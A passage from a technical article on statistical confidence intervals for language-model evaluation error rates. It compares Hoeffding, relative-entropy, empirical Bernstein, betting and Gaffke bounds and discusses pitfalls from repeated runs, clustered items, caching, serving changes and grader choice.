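Each additional run narrows the interval without adding information about μ. As the number of runs grows, the coverage falls towards 8%, which is the chance that exactly 50 of the 100 items fail. Coverage is still close to 95% with two runs only because Hoeffding's interval is wider than it needs to be for independent runs. The pooled Clopper–Pearson interval is narrower, and its coverage with three runs is 73%.

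Hoeffding's interval has much more excess width at low error rates. If 5% of items always fail and the rest never do, Hoeffding's pooled interval with three runs on each of 100 items still has coverage above 99%, but coverage is only about 90% for the narrower relative-entropy interval and 75% for Clopper–Pearson. The example suite's Clopper–Pearson interval of 2.8% to 8.1% is therefore valid for the fixed list of items but not for the population.

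Results are similar for more realistic populations. In the simulations by Zhou and colleagues, the pooled 95% Wilson interval contained the population rate in only 60% to 72% of the data sets, although it almost always contained the fixed-list rate.

### Intervals from item means

To repair the problem, the evaluator can apply the bounds to the m item means instead of the N runs. Each item mean lies between 0 and 1 and has expected value μ, and the means are independent because the items are. Hoeffding's half-width becomes

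ε = √(ln(2/α)/(2m)),

and the relative-entropy interval consists of every p with KL(q‖p) ≤ ln(2/α)/m. Bentkus's theorem, which also allows fractional scores, applies in the same way. The table compares the results for the example suite.

| Method | Fixed-list error rate, from 300 runs | Population error rate, from 100 item means |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0% to 12.8% | 0% to 18.6% |
| Relative entropy | 2.3% to 9.2% | 1.1% to 13.2% |
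| Bentkus | 2.5% to 8.8% | 1.3% to 12.7% |

With the relative-entropy or Bentkus interval, the evaluator could conclude that the error rate on these 100 items was below 10%. The same data do not support that conclusion for new items from the same source.

The number of runs per item does not appear in Hoeffding's formula for item means. With 100 items, the half-width is 13.6 points whether the evaluator runs each item once, three times or thirty times. Extra runs do bring the estimate closer to μ on average, and in the example, making three runs instead of one reduces its standard error by about 10%. The interval stays the same width because the bound allows for the worst case, in which all runs on an item agree. To get a narrower interval from extra runs, the evaluator needs one whose width depends on the observed variance of the item means.

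With a single run per item, every score is 0 or 1 and has the same chance μ of being an error, because the item is drawn at random. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval therefore applies to the population error rate. One sweep of the example suite produces between three and seven errors. If it produces five, the interval is 1.6% to 11.3%, narrower than any in the right-hand column even though it uses a third of the data. The intervals in that column are wider because they use item means, which can be fractions, and the binomial calculation works only for 0/1 scores. The evaluator has to choose the sweep before seeing the results, and two sweeps of the same suite can give quite different intervals.

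Evaluation software differs in how it handles repeated runs. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, averages the runs on each item by default before computing standard errors and intervals (Inspect, *Scoring Metrics*). Turning this averaging off gives the pooled calculation. lm-evaluation-harness, another widely used program, keeps only the first run of each item by default but can average the runs instead.

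The difference is largest for small suites with many repeats. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) notes that in fall 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis ran AIME25, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, ten times per model. Hoeffding's half-width for those 300 runs is 7.8 points if the target is the 30 problems and 24.8 points if it is competition problems in general.

### Items that share a source

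Item means are independent only if the items are independent. Many suites contain groups of related items, such as several questions about one passage or several bugs from one software repository. A model that misreads the passage may get every question about it wrong.

Miller measured the effect on real benchmarks using clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within each group. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, it was 1.9 times the ordinary one.

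Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested what happens when an evaluator draws the same number of problems from fewer sources. The experiment used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns grade-school mathematics questions into templates and fills each template with different names and numbers. Qiu generated 64 answers to every problem with a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. Each simulated evaluation used 100 problems, 16 answers per problem and the same mix of difficulty levels, so the designs differed only in the number of templates. The table shows results from 1,000 simulated evaluations per design.

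| Design | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, treating problems as independent | Coverage, resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 problem each | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates, 2 problems each | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates, 5 problems each | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates, 10 problems each | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary 95% interval stayed about 13.5 points wide in every design while the true spread more than tripled. Templates accounted for about three-quarters of the variance in success rates between problems, so a second problem from the same template added little information. A bootstrap that resamples whole templates worked better, but with ten templates it still fell well short of 95% coverage, because ten is too few to estimate how much templates differ.

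The Chernoff–Cramér and Hoeffding bounds can handle this structure in the same way as repeated runs, with one average per source. If sources contribute equally, n is the number of sources. For MGSM, this raises Hoeffding's half-width from 2.7 points to 8.6. For the design with ten templates, the half-width is 43 points, which is valid but far wider than one would expect from a standard deviation of 9.2 points.

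Qiu's alternative is to estimate the correlation within sources, ρ, from other data and widen the ordinary interval by a factor of √(1 + (V − 1)ρ), where V is the number of problems per source. With ρ = 0.74 and ten problems per template, the factor is 2.8. Estimates from 15 other questions brought coverage on the concentrated designs to 93–98%. The correction assumes that the correlation is similar in both sets of questions, so it offers no guarantee. Coverage was lower for the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts, at 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten.

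Sources matter less on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 repositories. Qiu analysed the public results of 129 submissions and found that repository differences accounted for only 3.4% of the variance in outcomes for the median submission. Estimates from 40 random tasks had a standard deviation of 7.1 points, compared with 9.0 points for 20 tasks from each of two repositories. The two-repository sample was therefore about as precise as 26 random tasks. An evaluator with only those two repositories could not have known that the loss of precision was so modest. Resampling the two repositories gave intervals with 53% coverage, and Hoeffding's half-width with two sources is 96 points.

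### Copied runs and shared seeds

Caching can also make runs depend on each other. To save money, many programs store a model's response and return it when the same prompt comes up again. The cache in LangChain, a popular software framework, keeps one response per prompt (Dai, Jia and colleagues, 2025, *Statistical Independence Aware Caching for LLM Workflows*), so a second run returns a copy of the first response.

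Copied runs invalidate pooled intervals even when the target is the error rate on the fixed list of items. Suppose each of 100 items fails half the time, and the second and third runs on every item are copies of the first. The number of failing items then has the same distribution as when items are drawn from the population of always-failing and always-passing items, so the pooled Hoeffding interval again has 87% coverage. Inspect avoids such copies by including the run number in the key it uses to look up stored responses, according to Inspect's *Caching*, although a user can switch that off.

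Fixing the random seed has a similar effect if the hardware reproduces the output exactly. If the evaluator wants to know how the system performs with that particular seed, each item's error probability is 0 or 1, so repeats do no harm but add no information. If users will run the system with other seeds, the repeats are copies, so the evaluator has only one observation per item.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* describes how this affects a comparison of two versions of a model. Suppose one version alone solves 12 items, the other alone solves 6, and every rerun gives the same results. In a test based on one run, the probability of a difference at least this large would be about 24% if the versions were equally accurate. An evaluator who counts three identical runs as independent has 36 items against 18, which lowers the apparent probability to about 2%, and more reruns can make it arbitrarily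 small.

The intervals based on item means remain valid in all of these cases as long as runs on different items are independent, no matter how the runs on a single item are related. An evaluator who isn't sure whether a provider or a program reuses responses can therefore use these intervals for the fixed list too, though they will be wider.

### Changes to the system during a test

A change in the system affects many items at once, so averaging over each item's runs does not help. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, checked whether the name of a hosted model always leads to the same configuration. For six model names over two months, they recorded the identifier that OpenAI returns with each response to mark the serving configuration. In 69,600 observations, no name had a stable enough configuration for later users to know which system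 an evaluator had tested, including names with a fixed date, which providers offer for this purpose. An evaluator can't tell from a new identifier alone whether the model behaves differently.

Some changes clearly affect behaviour. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three product changes in March and April 2026 reduced the quality of Anthropic's coding agent. Each change affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, so two evaluators testing the agent in the same week could have used different versions.

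Evidence of regular cycles is weaker. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave a dated snapshot of GPT-4o the same physics task ten times every three hours for almost three months, collecting 6,930 answers. They attribute about 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages to daily and weekly cycles, possibly because providers economise when servers are busy. However, single scores had a standard deviation of 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, so sampling alone would give averages of ten independent scores a variance of about 0.0068. Their published cycle strengths imply that the averages had a total variance of about 0.0069, which leaves very little for real changes over time.

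*GardenBench* (2026), which repeats the same tasks every day, found only mild daily variation for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in the second half of August 2026, and wider swings for two DeepSeek V4 models. No model's scores had a consistent trend. Daily scores would fluctuate somewhat even if a system never changed, so these swings alone do not show that the providers altered anything.

Hoeffding's bound allows every run to have a different error probability. If a provider changes the system halfway through a test, for reasons unrelated to the results, the pooled interval is still valid for the average error probability over the runs the evaluator made, but not for the system's error rate next month. Suppose a system has an error rate of 4% on half of all days and 8% on the others. An evaluator who makes every run on one day will estimate 4% or 8% instead of the long-run average of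 6%. Spreading the runs over many days would reduce this error, but adding items or runs on the same day would not.

### Items that are not a random sample

The bounds do not account for bias in how items are selected. In Qiu's analysis of SWE-bench, choosing repositories with equal probability and then taking tasks from each gave small repositories more weight than they have in the full set of 500 tasks. This lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points compared with the full set. An evaluator can correct for this by weighting the tasks, because the selection rule and the full list are both known.

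Usually neither is known, and some kinds of task have no chance of selection. Suppose the example suite is a random sample from 80% of the tasks that users bring to a system, and the other 20% are too long or too hard to grade. The relative-entropy interval of 1.1% to 13.2% applies to the 80%. The error rate on the other 20% could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the rate over all tasks lies between 0.8 × 1.1% and 0.8 × 13.2% + 20%, or 0.9% to 30.6%. To narrow this range, the evaluator would have to test some of the missing tasks or make an assumption about them.

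### Graders and prompts

All runs in an evaluation usually share a grader and a prompt template. If the grader is too strict on every item, the errors do not average out. Suppose reasonable graders differ in their average verdict with variance σ_G², and the evaluator picks J of them at random. The variance of the score then includes a term σ_G²/J, which does not depend on the number of items or runs.

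Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, showed this with 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. Three language models judged each match under five prompts, and the target was the average verdict over all 15 combinations. An ordinary 95% interval from a single judge and prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 matches per sample, but only 78% with 2,000. More matches narrowed the interval around that one combination's average verdict instead of the average over all 15.

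In safety testing, the choice of judge can matter more than anything else. Messing had three judges assess 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between judges, including those specific to particular responses or prompts, accounted for 73% of the variance in the estimated average. Differences between the responses accounted for 21%, and repeated calls to the same judge for less than 0.5%. These shares are rough because they rest on three judges, but they were similar whichever judge Messing left out. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would roughly halve the standard error, at nine times the cost.

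Asking the same judge again helps little because it tends to repeat its mistakes. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by one model were equivalent to between one and two independent ratings. For the model with the most correlated ratings, doubling the number of ratings from ten to twenty raised the equivalent number of independent ratings only from 1.116 to 1.123.

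A grader can also be less accurate on some inputs than on others. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (Żatuchin, 2026) used an automatic classifier to rate how positively language models described brands in eight languages. The classifier rated 36% of the English answers as negative, but fewer than 1% of the others. Of the eight languages, only English was in the classifier's documented training data for this task, so the gap may reflect the classifier as much as the answers.

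Prompts usually matter less than judges, but not always. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, Messing found that four wordings of the prompt gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. A fifth had no instruction to answer with a letter, and many of its answers ran past the length limit. Counting those overlong answers as errors would have raised the share of the variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%.

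An agent's score can depend on the surrounding software, just as a model's score can depend on the prompt. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, bases its intervals only on reruns of the same 89 tasks. For 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, these intervals don't overlap. When Messing added the variation between tasks and between six agent programs, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. The published intervals can still be right for those 89 tasks with that particular software.

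Hoeffding's bound could in principle also cover the choice of grader. The evaluator would draw graders at random and treat each one's error rate as an independent observation. With three graders, the half-width would be 78 percentage points. It is more practical to define the target as the error rate measured with this grader and this prompt. The evaluator then needs separate evidence, such as a sample of human verdicts, to estimate how far that rate is from the true error rate.

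## Bounds that adapt to the observed variance

Adding runs to the same items does not narrow Hoeffding's interval for the population error rate. It can narrow an interval that depends on the variance of the item means, but the evaluator has to estimate this variance from a small sample.

### When the variance is known

Sergei Bernstein in the 1920s and George Bennett in 1962 found exponential bounds that use the variance. Suppose an evaluator has m independent item means between 0 and 1, each with expected value μ and variance σ². The proof of Bennett's inequality follows Hoeffding's but replaces Hoeffding's lemma. The ratio (eˣ − 1 − x)/x² grows with x, and an item mean Y can exceed μ by at most 1, so for u > 0

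exp(u(Y − μ)) ≤ 1 + u(Y − μ) + (Y − μ)²(eᵘ − 1 − u).

Taking expected values removes the middle term and turns the square into σ². Since 1 + x is at most eˣ,

E[exp(u(Y − μ))] ≤ exp(σ²(eᵘ − 1 − u)).

For small u, the exponent is approximately σ²u²/2. Hoeffding's lemma has u²/8 in the same place, which is what σ² = 1/4 would give.

Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, state the result as a confidence bound. In two-sided form, the half-width is

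√(2σ² ln(2/α)/m) + ln(2/α)/(3m).

The first term is Hoeffding's half-width multiplied by 2σ. The second term allows for rare large scores and shrinks faster as m grows. If the variance of the item means in the example suite were known to be 0.039, the half-width would be 5.4 + 1.2 = 6.6 percentage points, compared with Hoeffding's 13.6. Bernstein's inequality has a similar form and gives a slightly wider interval.

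Evaluators rarely know σ². It depends on how much difficulty varies across the population and how consistently the system behaves, so a figure from an earlier model may be wrong. The relative-entropy bound doesn't require σ² because it assumes a variance of μ(1 − μ), which can be too high for averages of several runs.

Replacing σ² with the observed variance is also unsafe, as Jain and colleagues point out. Suppose 1.3% of the items in a population always fail and the rest never do. A sample of 100 items will contain no failing items 27% of the time. In those samples, the observed variance is 0 and the interval runs from 0 to 1.2%, which excludes the true rate of 1.3%.

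### Estimating the variance from the sample

Maurer and Pontil solve this problem in two steps. They first find an upper limit on the standard deviation and then use that limit in Bennett's inequality. Let s² be the sample variance, the sum of squared distances from the average divided by m − 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

σ ≤ s + √(2 ln(1/δ)/(m − 1)).

The proof depends on how much one item can affect the sample variance s². Replacing one item mean can lower m × s² by at most 1, and by only a little when the item means are close together. When the true variance is small, the sample variance is therefore unlikely to be far below it.

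Each end of a two-sided interval may miss with probability α/2. Maurer and Pontil divide this equally between the limit on σ and Bennett's inequality, so both use L = ln(4/α). Substituting the limit on σ into Bennett's first term gives √(2s²L/m) plus at most 2L/(m − 1). Bennett's second term adds at most L/(3(m − 1)). The half-width of the *empirical Bernstein interval* is therefore

√(2s² ln(4/α)/m) + 7 ln(4/α)/(3(m − 1)).

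In the example suite, s² is 0.0390 and ln(4/0.05) is 4.38. The first term is 5.8 points and the second is 10.3, so the half-width is 16.2 points. This is wider than Hoeffding's 13.6, even though the observed variance is less than a sixth of the maximum Hoeffding's bound allows for. The interval is wider because, with 100 items, the method adds 0.298 to the observed standard deviation of 0.197. The resulting upper limit is 0.495, so the method cannot rule out a standard deviation almost as large as the maximum of 0.5.

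The table gives half-widths in percentage points for larger suites with the same average and variance. The relative-entropy interval is not symmetric, so its entry is half its total width.

| Items | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Bennett, variance known | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

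With 1,000 items, the correction term falls to 1.0 point, and the empirical Bernstein interval is a third narrower than Hoeffding's. At this variance, the empirical Bernstein interval becomes narrower than Hoeffding's at about 180 items. With fewer than 59 items, it is wider whatever the variance, because the correction term alone exceeds Hoeffding's half-width. For a suite of 30 competition problems, the correction term is 35 points.

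The relative-entropy interval is narrower than the empirical Bernstein interval in every row, although it does not use the observed variance. At an error rate of 5%, single scores of 0 and 1 have a variance of 0.0475, and the item means are only slightly less variable. The empirical Bernstein interval would need more than a million items to be as narrow as the relative-entropy interval. It does better when the error rate is moderate and most items have mixed results. For example, if each of 1,000 items fails half the time and is run three times, the variance of the item means is 0.083. The empirical Bernstein half-width is then 3.7 points, compared with 4.3 for both Hoeffding's bound and relative entropy.

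### Smaller corrections

Several later results reduce the looseness that estimating the variance adds to the bound. The 2025 textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* notes that Gao and Zhou replaced m − 1 with m in the correction term for samples of five or more. In the example, this tightens the bound by only 0.1 points.

A better limit on the variance helps more. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), which studies agents that reuse a benchmark to check changes to themselves, relies on the variance never exceeding the expected squared score. Because the squares lie within a known range, the relative-entropy bound gives an upper limit on their expected value. This limit is close to the observed average when most squares are near 0. The paper applies the method to differences between two systems, which lie between −1 and 1. For the example's 100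 item means, which lie between 0 and 1, the same method limits the standard deviation to 0.36 instead of 0.495. The half-width is then 12.1 points, slightly less than Hoeffding's.

Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2025), in *Sharp Empirical Bernstein Inequalities for the Variance of Bounded Random Variables*, derive bounds on the variance. In large samples, the main term of these bounds matches what Bernstein's inequality would give if the quantities it needs were known. They report that their bounds outperform the type of variance bound that Maurer and Pontil use, both in theory and in experiments.

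Waudby-Smith and Ramdas avoid the separate limit on the variance. Their empirical Bernstein interval updates its variance estimate after each observation and weights each observation using only the earlier ones. It replaces ln(4/α) with ln(2/α) in the limiting width, which makes 95% intervals about 8% narrower in large samples. It is a special case of a more general method based on betting.

### Betting against a candidate error rate

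To test whether the population error rate could be p, imagine a bettor who starts with one unit of money and bets on the item means in turn. Before seeing item i, the bettor chooses a stake λ_i. The item mean Y_i then multiplies the bettor's wealth by

1 + λ_i(Y_i − p).

A positive stake increases wealth when the item mean is above p, and a negative stake does so when it is below. The stake must lie between −1/(1 − p) and 1/p to keep wealth from becoming negative.

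If the true error rate is p, Y_i − p is zero on average, so each multiplier has an expected value of 1. This holds even if the bettor chooses each stake after seeing the earlier items. The bettor's expected final wealth is therefore 1 under any strategy. By Markov's inequality, the chance of finishing with 20 or more is at most 1/20. More generally, an evaluator who rejects p when final wealth is at least 1/α rejects the true error rate with probability at most α. The confidence interval contains every candidate that the evaluator does not reject.

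A two-sided test needs one bettor who expects a rate above p and another who expects a rate below it. Each starts with one unit of wealth, and the evaluator rejects p if either bettor's wealth reaches 2/α, which is 40 at 95% confidence.

Take the candidate p = 15% in the example suite, with a constant stake of −1. Each of the 93 clean items multiplies wealth by 1.15. An item with one error in three runs multiplies it by 0.82, an item with two errors by 0.48, and an item with three errors by 0.15. The final wealth is

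1.15⁹³ × 0.82² × 0.48² × 0.15³ ≈ 232,

using unrounded multipliers. This is well above 40, so the interval excludes 15%. For p = 10%, even the best constant stake, chosen with hindsight, would end with only about 7, so 10% stays in the interval.

Ville's inequality strengthens Markov's by showing that the chance of wealth ever reaching 1/α is also at most α. The evaluator can therefore reject p as soon as wealth reaches 1/α, even if later items would have reduced the wealth. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses betting to stop evaluations early.

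### Choosing the stakes

The coverage guarantee holds for any stakes, but the width depends on them. The Chernoff–Cramér bound corresponds to one particular choice. For each p, find the observed rate a at which KL(a‖p) equals ln(2/α)/m, and use the constant stake

λ = (a − p)/(p(1 − p)).

If all scores are 0 or 1, the bettor reaches 2/α exactly when the observed rate is at least as far from p as a is. This gives the relative-entropy interval.

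When item means are fractional, the same stakes leave the bettor with at least as much wealth as 0/1 scores with the same average would. Two items with a mean of ½, for instance, multiply wealth by (1 + λ(½ − p))², which is more than the product of the multipliers for one item at 0 and one at 1. The interval is therefore never wider than the relative-entropy interval. For the example suite, it narrows from 1.1%–13.2% to 1.4%–12.4%.

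Waudby-Smith and Ramdas let the bettor learn the variance along the way. They recommend stakes of size √(2 ln(2/α)/(m v)), where v is an estimate of the variance from the earlier items that starts at 1/4. A cap at half or three-quarters of the maximum stake prevents the bettor from losing nearly everything on one item. The formula comes from approximating the logarithm of final wealth by

λ × Σ(Y_i − p) − (λ²/2) × Σ(Y_i − p)².

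Low variance makes the second sum small, so the bettor can stake more, and wealth grows faster when p is wrong.

In their simulations, betting intervals were much narrower than Hoeffding or empirical Bernstein intervals, especially for skewed scores with low variance. Jain and colleagues compared methods on numerical integrals with known bounds and found that betting intervals were narrower than the updated empirical Bernstein intervals about 92% of the time. Ordinary normal-theory intervals, which have no coverage guarantee, were narrower than the betting intervals 99.6% of the time.

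A disadvantage of adaptive stakes is that the interval depends on the order of the items. To reduce this dependence, an evaluator can shuffle the items many times, average the wealth over the shuffles and apply Markov's inequality to the average. If the suite lists items by topic or difficulty, the evaluator should shuffle them before betting in any case, because an item's position would otherwise carry information about its difficulty.

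### How close betting comes to the best possible width

Shekhar and Ramdas proved a lower limit on the width of any valid interval. The limit depends on how hard it is to distinguish the true distribution of scores from one with a different mean, which they measure by the smallest relative entropy between the true distribution and any distribution on the same range whose mean is at least p. For 0/1 scores with true error rate μ, this is KL(μ‖p). If p is the rate above μ at which this quantity reaches 2.65/n, where n is the number of observations, then no 95% method can guarantee a width smaller than p − μ. With one run on each of 100 items and a true error rate of 5%, the limit is 6.6 percentage points.

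They also showed that a version of the betting interval nearly attains this limit. Its width has the same form, apart from a factor of 2 and an extra term that grows with ln n. In large samples, with suitable stakes, the betting interval is at least as narrow as the Bernstein interval computed from the true variance.

These results explain why betting adapts well to different distributions, but they are little help in predicting the width of its intervals in a small evaluation. With 100 observations, the extra term in one form of the theorem raises 2.65 to about 12, so simulations are more informative at this size.

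### Recalculating the stakes

*STaR-Bets* (Voráček and Orabona, 2025) improves the betting method for a fixed number of observations. The evaluator only needs to know whether the bettor reaches the target by the end, so money beyond the target has no value. A bettor with half the target and one fair coin toss left should stake everything, and one who has reached the target should stop.

Their bettor therefore recalculates the stake before each observation. For a one-sided limit with error probability δ, the target is 1/δ, and the stake has the size

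√(2 ln(target/current wealth)/(observations left × v)),

where v estimates the average squared distance of the scores from the candidate mean. The same change can improve older bounds. Voráček and Orabona prove that recalculating the stake in Hoeffding's bound never makes the interval wider and sometimes makes it narrower. In one illustration with 1,000 observations, a bettor using Bernstein's bound with a constant stake reached the target and later fell below it. The recalculating bettor stopped in time.

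The tests of STaR-Bets used simulated 0/1 scores and scores between 0 and 1 drawn from beta distributions. The main comparison of widths used 1,000 fresh samples at each of several sizes from 8 to 256. The tests also used sample sizes of 10, 50 and 500 for beta distributions and 30 and 1,000 for 0/1 scores.

| Alternative | Result in the tests |
|---|---|
| Betting interval of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas | wider than STaR-Bets, with coverage usually near 100% |
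| Clopper–Pearson, 0/1 scores | often wider in small samples, nearly the same in large ones |
| Clopper–Pearson with randomisation, 0/1 scores | slightly narrower with 30 observations, nearly the same with 1,000 |
| Student's t interval, beta scores | sometimes narrower, but with coverage clearly below 95% in those cases |

The comparison with Clopper–Pearson is less surprising given that STaR-Bets also uses randomisation. If wealth ends below the target, the program draws a random number that can still lead it to reject the candidate. For example, finishing with half the target gives a 50% chance of rejection. The coverage guarantee still holds, but the result depends partly on the random draw and the order of the data.

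The theoretical guarantee is also more limited than the experiments suggest. Voráček and Orabona prove that a version without recalculation approaches a half-width of √(2 ln(2/α)) standard errors, or 2.72 at 95% confidence. The normal interval's half-width is 1.96 standard errors, and some intervals with guaranteed coverage also approach that width, although Voráček and Orabona describe theirs as optimal. How much the recalculation helps is still an open question.

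### Bounds designed for small samples

Other methods use the whole distribution of scores instead of only their average and variance. In 1969, T. W. Anderson put a band around the observed cumulative distribution, the curve that shows what share of the scores lies at or below each value. The true curve lies inside the band with high probability, so the smallest and largest means of the curves that fit inside the band are limits for the true mean.

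Anderson's limits are never looser than Hoeffding's at the usual confidence levels, but they are hardly better for an evaluation with few errors. With 100 items, the upper limit is calculated by moving about 13.4% of the items from the lowest scores to the maximum. In the example suite, this moves clean items from 0 to 1 and raises the average from 5% to 18.4%. Hoeffding's upper limit is 18.6%.

*Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2021) presents a family of bounds that improves on Anderson's. The evaluator first chooses a rule for ranking possible samples, such as by their average squared score. A computer then draws random heights for the cumulative curve and finds the largest mean they allow among all samples that rank no higher than the observed one. Repeating this thousands of times and taking the 95% quantile of the results gives a one-sided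 95% upper limit. With 50 observations and 10,000 repetitions, the calculation takes a few seconds.

One member of the family is at least as tight as Anderson's bound on every sample. Knowing which scores are possible can tighten these bounds and never loosens them. This applies to item means from two or three runs, which take only three or four values. If the only possible scores are 0 and 1, ranking samples by their average gives the Clopper–Pearson limit.

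Phan and colleagues simulated 10,000 samples at each size from three distributions: one concentrated near 0, one uniform and one concentrated near 1. For all three, their bounds were tighter on average than Hoeffding's and the empirical Bernstein bound. In small samples from the first two distributions, Student's t intervals contained the true mean less often than their stated confidence level. Voráček and Orabona later found that STaR-Bets gave narrower bounds than Phan and colleagues' method, even with 10 to 50 observations.

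Gaffke's interval, the extension of Clopper–Pearson to fractional scores, is simpler and narrower. In 2021, Phan and colleagues noted that its limits were remarkably tight but knew of no proof that it was valid. Ming and colleagues have since proved that it is. Abraham calculated expected widths for scores of 0, ½ and 1, which are the possible item means with two runs. Gaffke's interval was 17% to 20% narrower than the betting interval of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas and 19% to 37% narrower than Anderson's. The conclusions were the same with five possible scores, so they should also hold for the four possible means with three runs.

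The methods give these 95% intervals for the population error rate in the example suite.

| Method, applied to 100 item means | Interval |
|---|---|
| Empirical Bernstein | 0% to 21.2% |
| Hoeffding | 0% to 18.6% |
| Anderson | 0% to 18.4% |
| Bernstein with a limit on the squared scores | 0% to 17.1% |
| Relative entropy | 1.1% to 13.2% |
| Bentkus | 1.3% to 12.7% |
| Betting with the constant stakes described above | 1.4% to 12.4% |
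| Gaffke | 1.9% to 10.8% |

Gaffke's interval is less than half as wide as Hoeffding's, but it still doesn't exclude a population error rate of 10%. In large samples it approaches the normal interval. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (2026) calls Gaffke's interval the previous empirical state of the art and aims for the same large-sample width through betting. It works out the best stakes for an idealised experiment with normally distributed data, then imitates them with the real scores.

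### What extra runs add

More runs per item can narrow these intervals, but only as far as they reduce the variance of the item means. In the example suite, three runs lower the standard deviation of an item mean by about 10%, and unlimited runs could lower it by at most 15%.

Gaffke's interval improves by about this much. With one run per item and five errors, it equals the Clopper–Pearson interval of 1.6% to 11.3%, which is 9.7 points wide. With three runs per item, it is 8.9 points wide.

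More runs per item narrow the empirical Bernstein interval noticeably only when the suite is large enough for the interval's first term, which depends on the variance, to matter. For the same 1,000 items that each fail half the time, raising the number of runs per item from three to ten lowers the half-width from 3.7 to 2.5 points, and the correction term accounts for 1.0 point in both cases. With 100 such items, the correction term is 10.3 points regardless of the number of runs.

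New items would help more than repeats if both cost the same. Jain and colleagues prove that, for a fixed total number of observations, averaging ordinary independent repeats never narrows a Bennett interval. Repeats do best when every item has the same error probability. If that probability is 5%, Bennett's half-width is 3.8 points with 300 items and one run each. It is 4.6 points with 100 items and three runs each, because the first term stays the same but the second triples. If the items instead differ as much as in the example suite, the half-width for 100 items and three runs each is 6.6 points.

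### Variance on a fixed list

Not all of these methods work for the fixed-list error rate. The betting argument holds only if every item mean has the same expected value, given the earlier ones. Suppose the first half of a suite's items never fail and the second half always fail, so the fixed-list error rate is 50%. A bettor who tests that rate with a stake of −1 multiplies their wealth by 1.5 on each early item. Their wealth passes 40 after ten items, and the evaluator wrongly rejects the true rate.

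The guarantee still holds if the stake stays constant and the evaluator checks wealth only at the end. The expected final wealth is then the product of 1 + λ(p_i − p̄) over the items, where p̄ is the fixed-list rate. These factors average 1, so their product is at most 1 by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, which also extends the Chernoff–Cramér bound to unequal items.

Maurer and Pontil prove their interval for independent scores with different means, so it remains valid on a fixed list, but it helps little there because the sample variance includes differences in difficulty between items, which are not noise when the list is fixed. For the example's 300 pooled runs, its half-width is 7.2 points, compared with 7.8 for Hoeffding's. If the evaluator knew that the average within-item variance was 0.0133, Bennett's inequality would give a half-width of 2.2 points. Getting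 closer to 2.2 requires estimating the variance from repeated runs of the same item, which is why Cheng and colleagues count disagreements within tasks and Ye calculates the variance that each candidate mix of item difficulties would produce.

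## Using agreement between repeated runs

Two independent runs of item i disagree with probability 2p_i(1 − p_i), so half the share of disagreeing pairs estimates the average within-item variance. When the list of items is fixed, this variance is the only source of noise. The estimate requires no assumption about how difficulty varies between items.

The same idea works for partial credit. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows that the difference between two runs of one model has twice the variance of a single run on the same question. For k runs scored 0 or 1, with an observed error rate of q_i on item i, averaging over all pairs gives

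k/(k − 1) × q_i(1 − q_i),

which is the estimator that Zhou and colleagues use.

This estimate requires more than one run per item, because the expected value of any quantity computed from one run is a constant plus a multiple of p_i, whereas the variance contains p_i². Ye uses a general form of this argument, in which n runs per item allow unbiased estimates only of polynomials in p_i of degree n or less.

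Comparing runs item by item gives a much more precise estimate of run-to-run noise than comparing total scores. Wang simulated 100 questions with five runs each and a 50% chance of success on every run. The variance estimate based on the five total scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate based on individual questions. The estimate from total scores is typically off by about 70%, compared with about 3% for the estimate from individual questions. A few repeats can be enough to learn how noisy a suite is. Zhou and colleagues used two or three runs on half of their problems to predict the intraclass correlation on the other half, with an average error of 0.09 to 0.11. Using all five runs would only have reduced the error to 0.08.

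Disagreement rates differ widely between models. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) compares two runs for each of 4,116 model-query pairs. The two runs gave different results for 221 pairs, or 5.4%. The rate was 0% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 10.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Two runs aren't enough to tell whether such differences come from ordinary randomness or from a temporary fault in one of them.

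A model can be inconsistent even if its observed disagreement rate is 0%. If 1% of pairs disagree on average, a sample of 220 pairs has about an 11% chance of containing no disagreements. A valid interval therefore needs an upper limit on the disagreement rate.

### Random selection as the source of the guarantee

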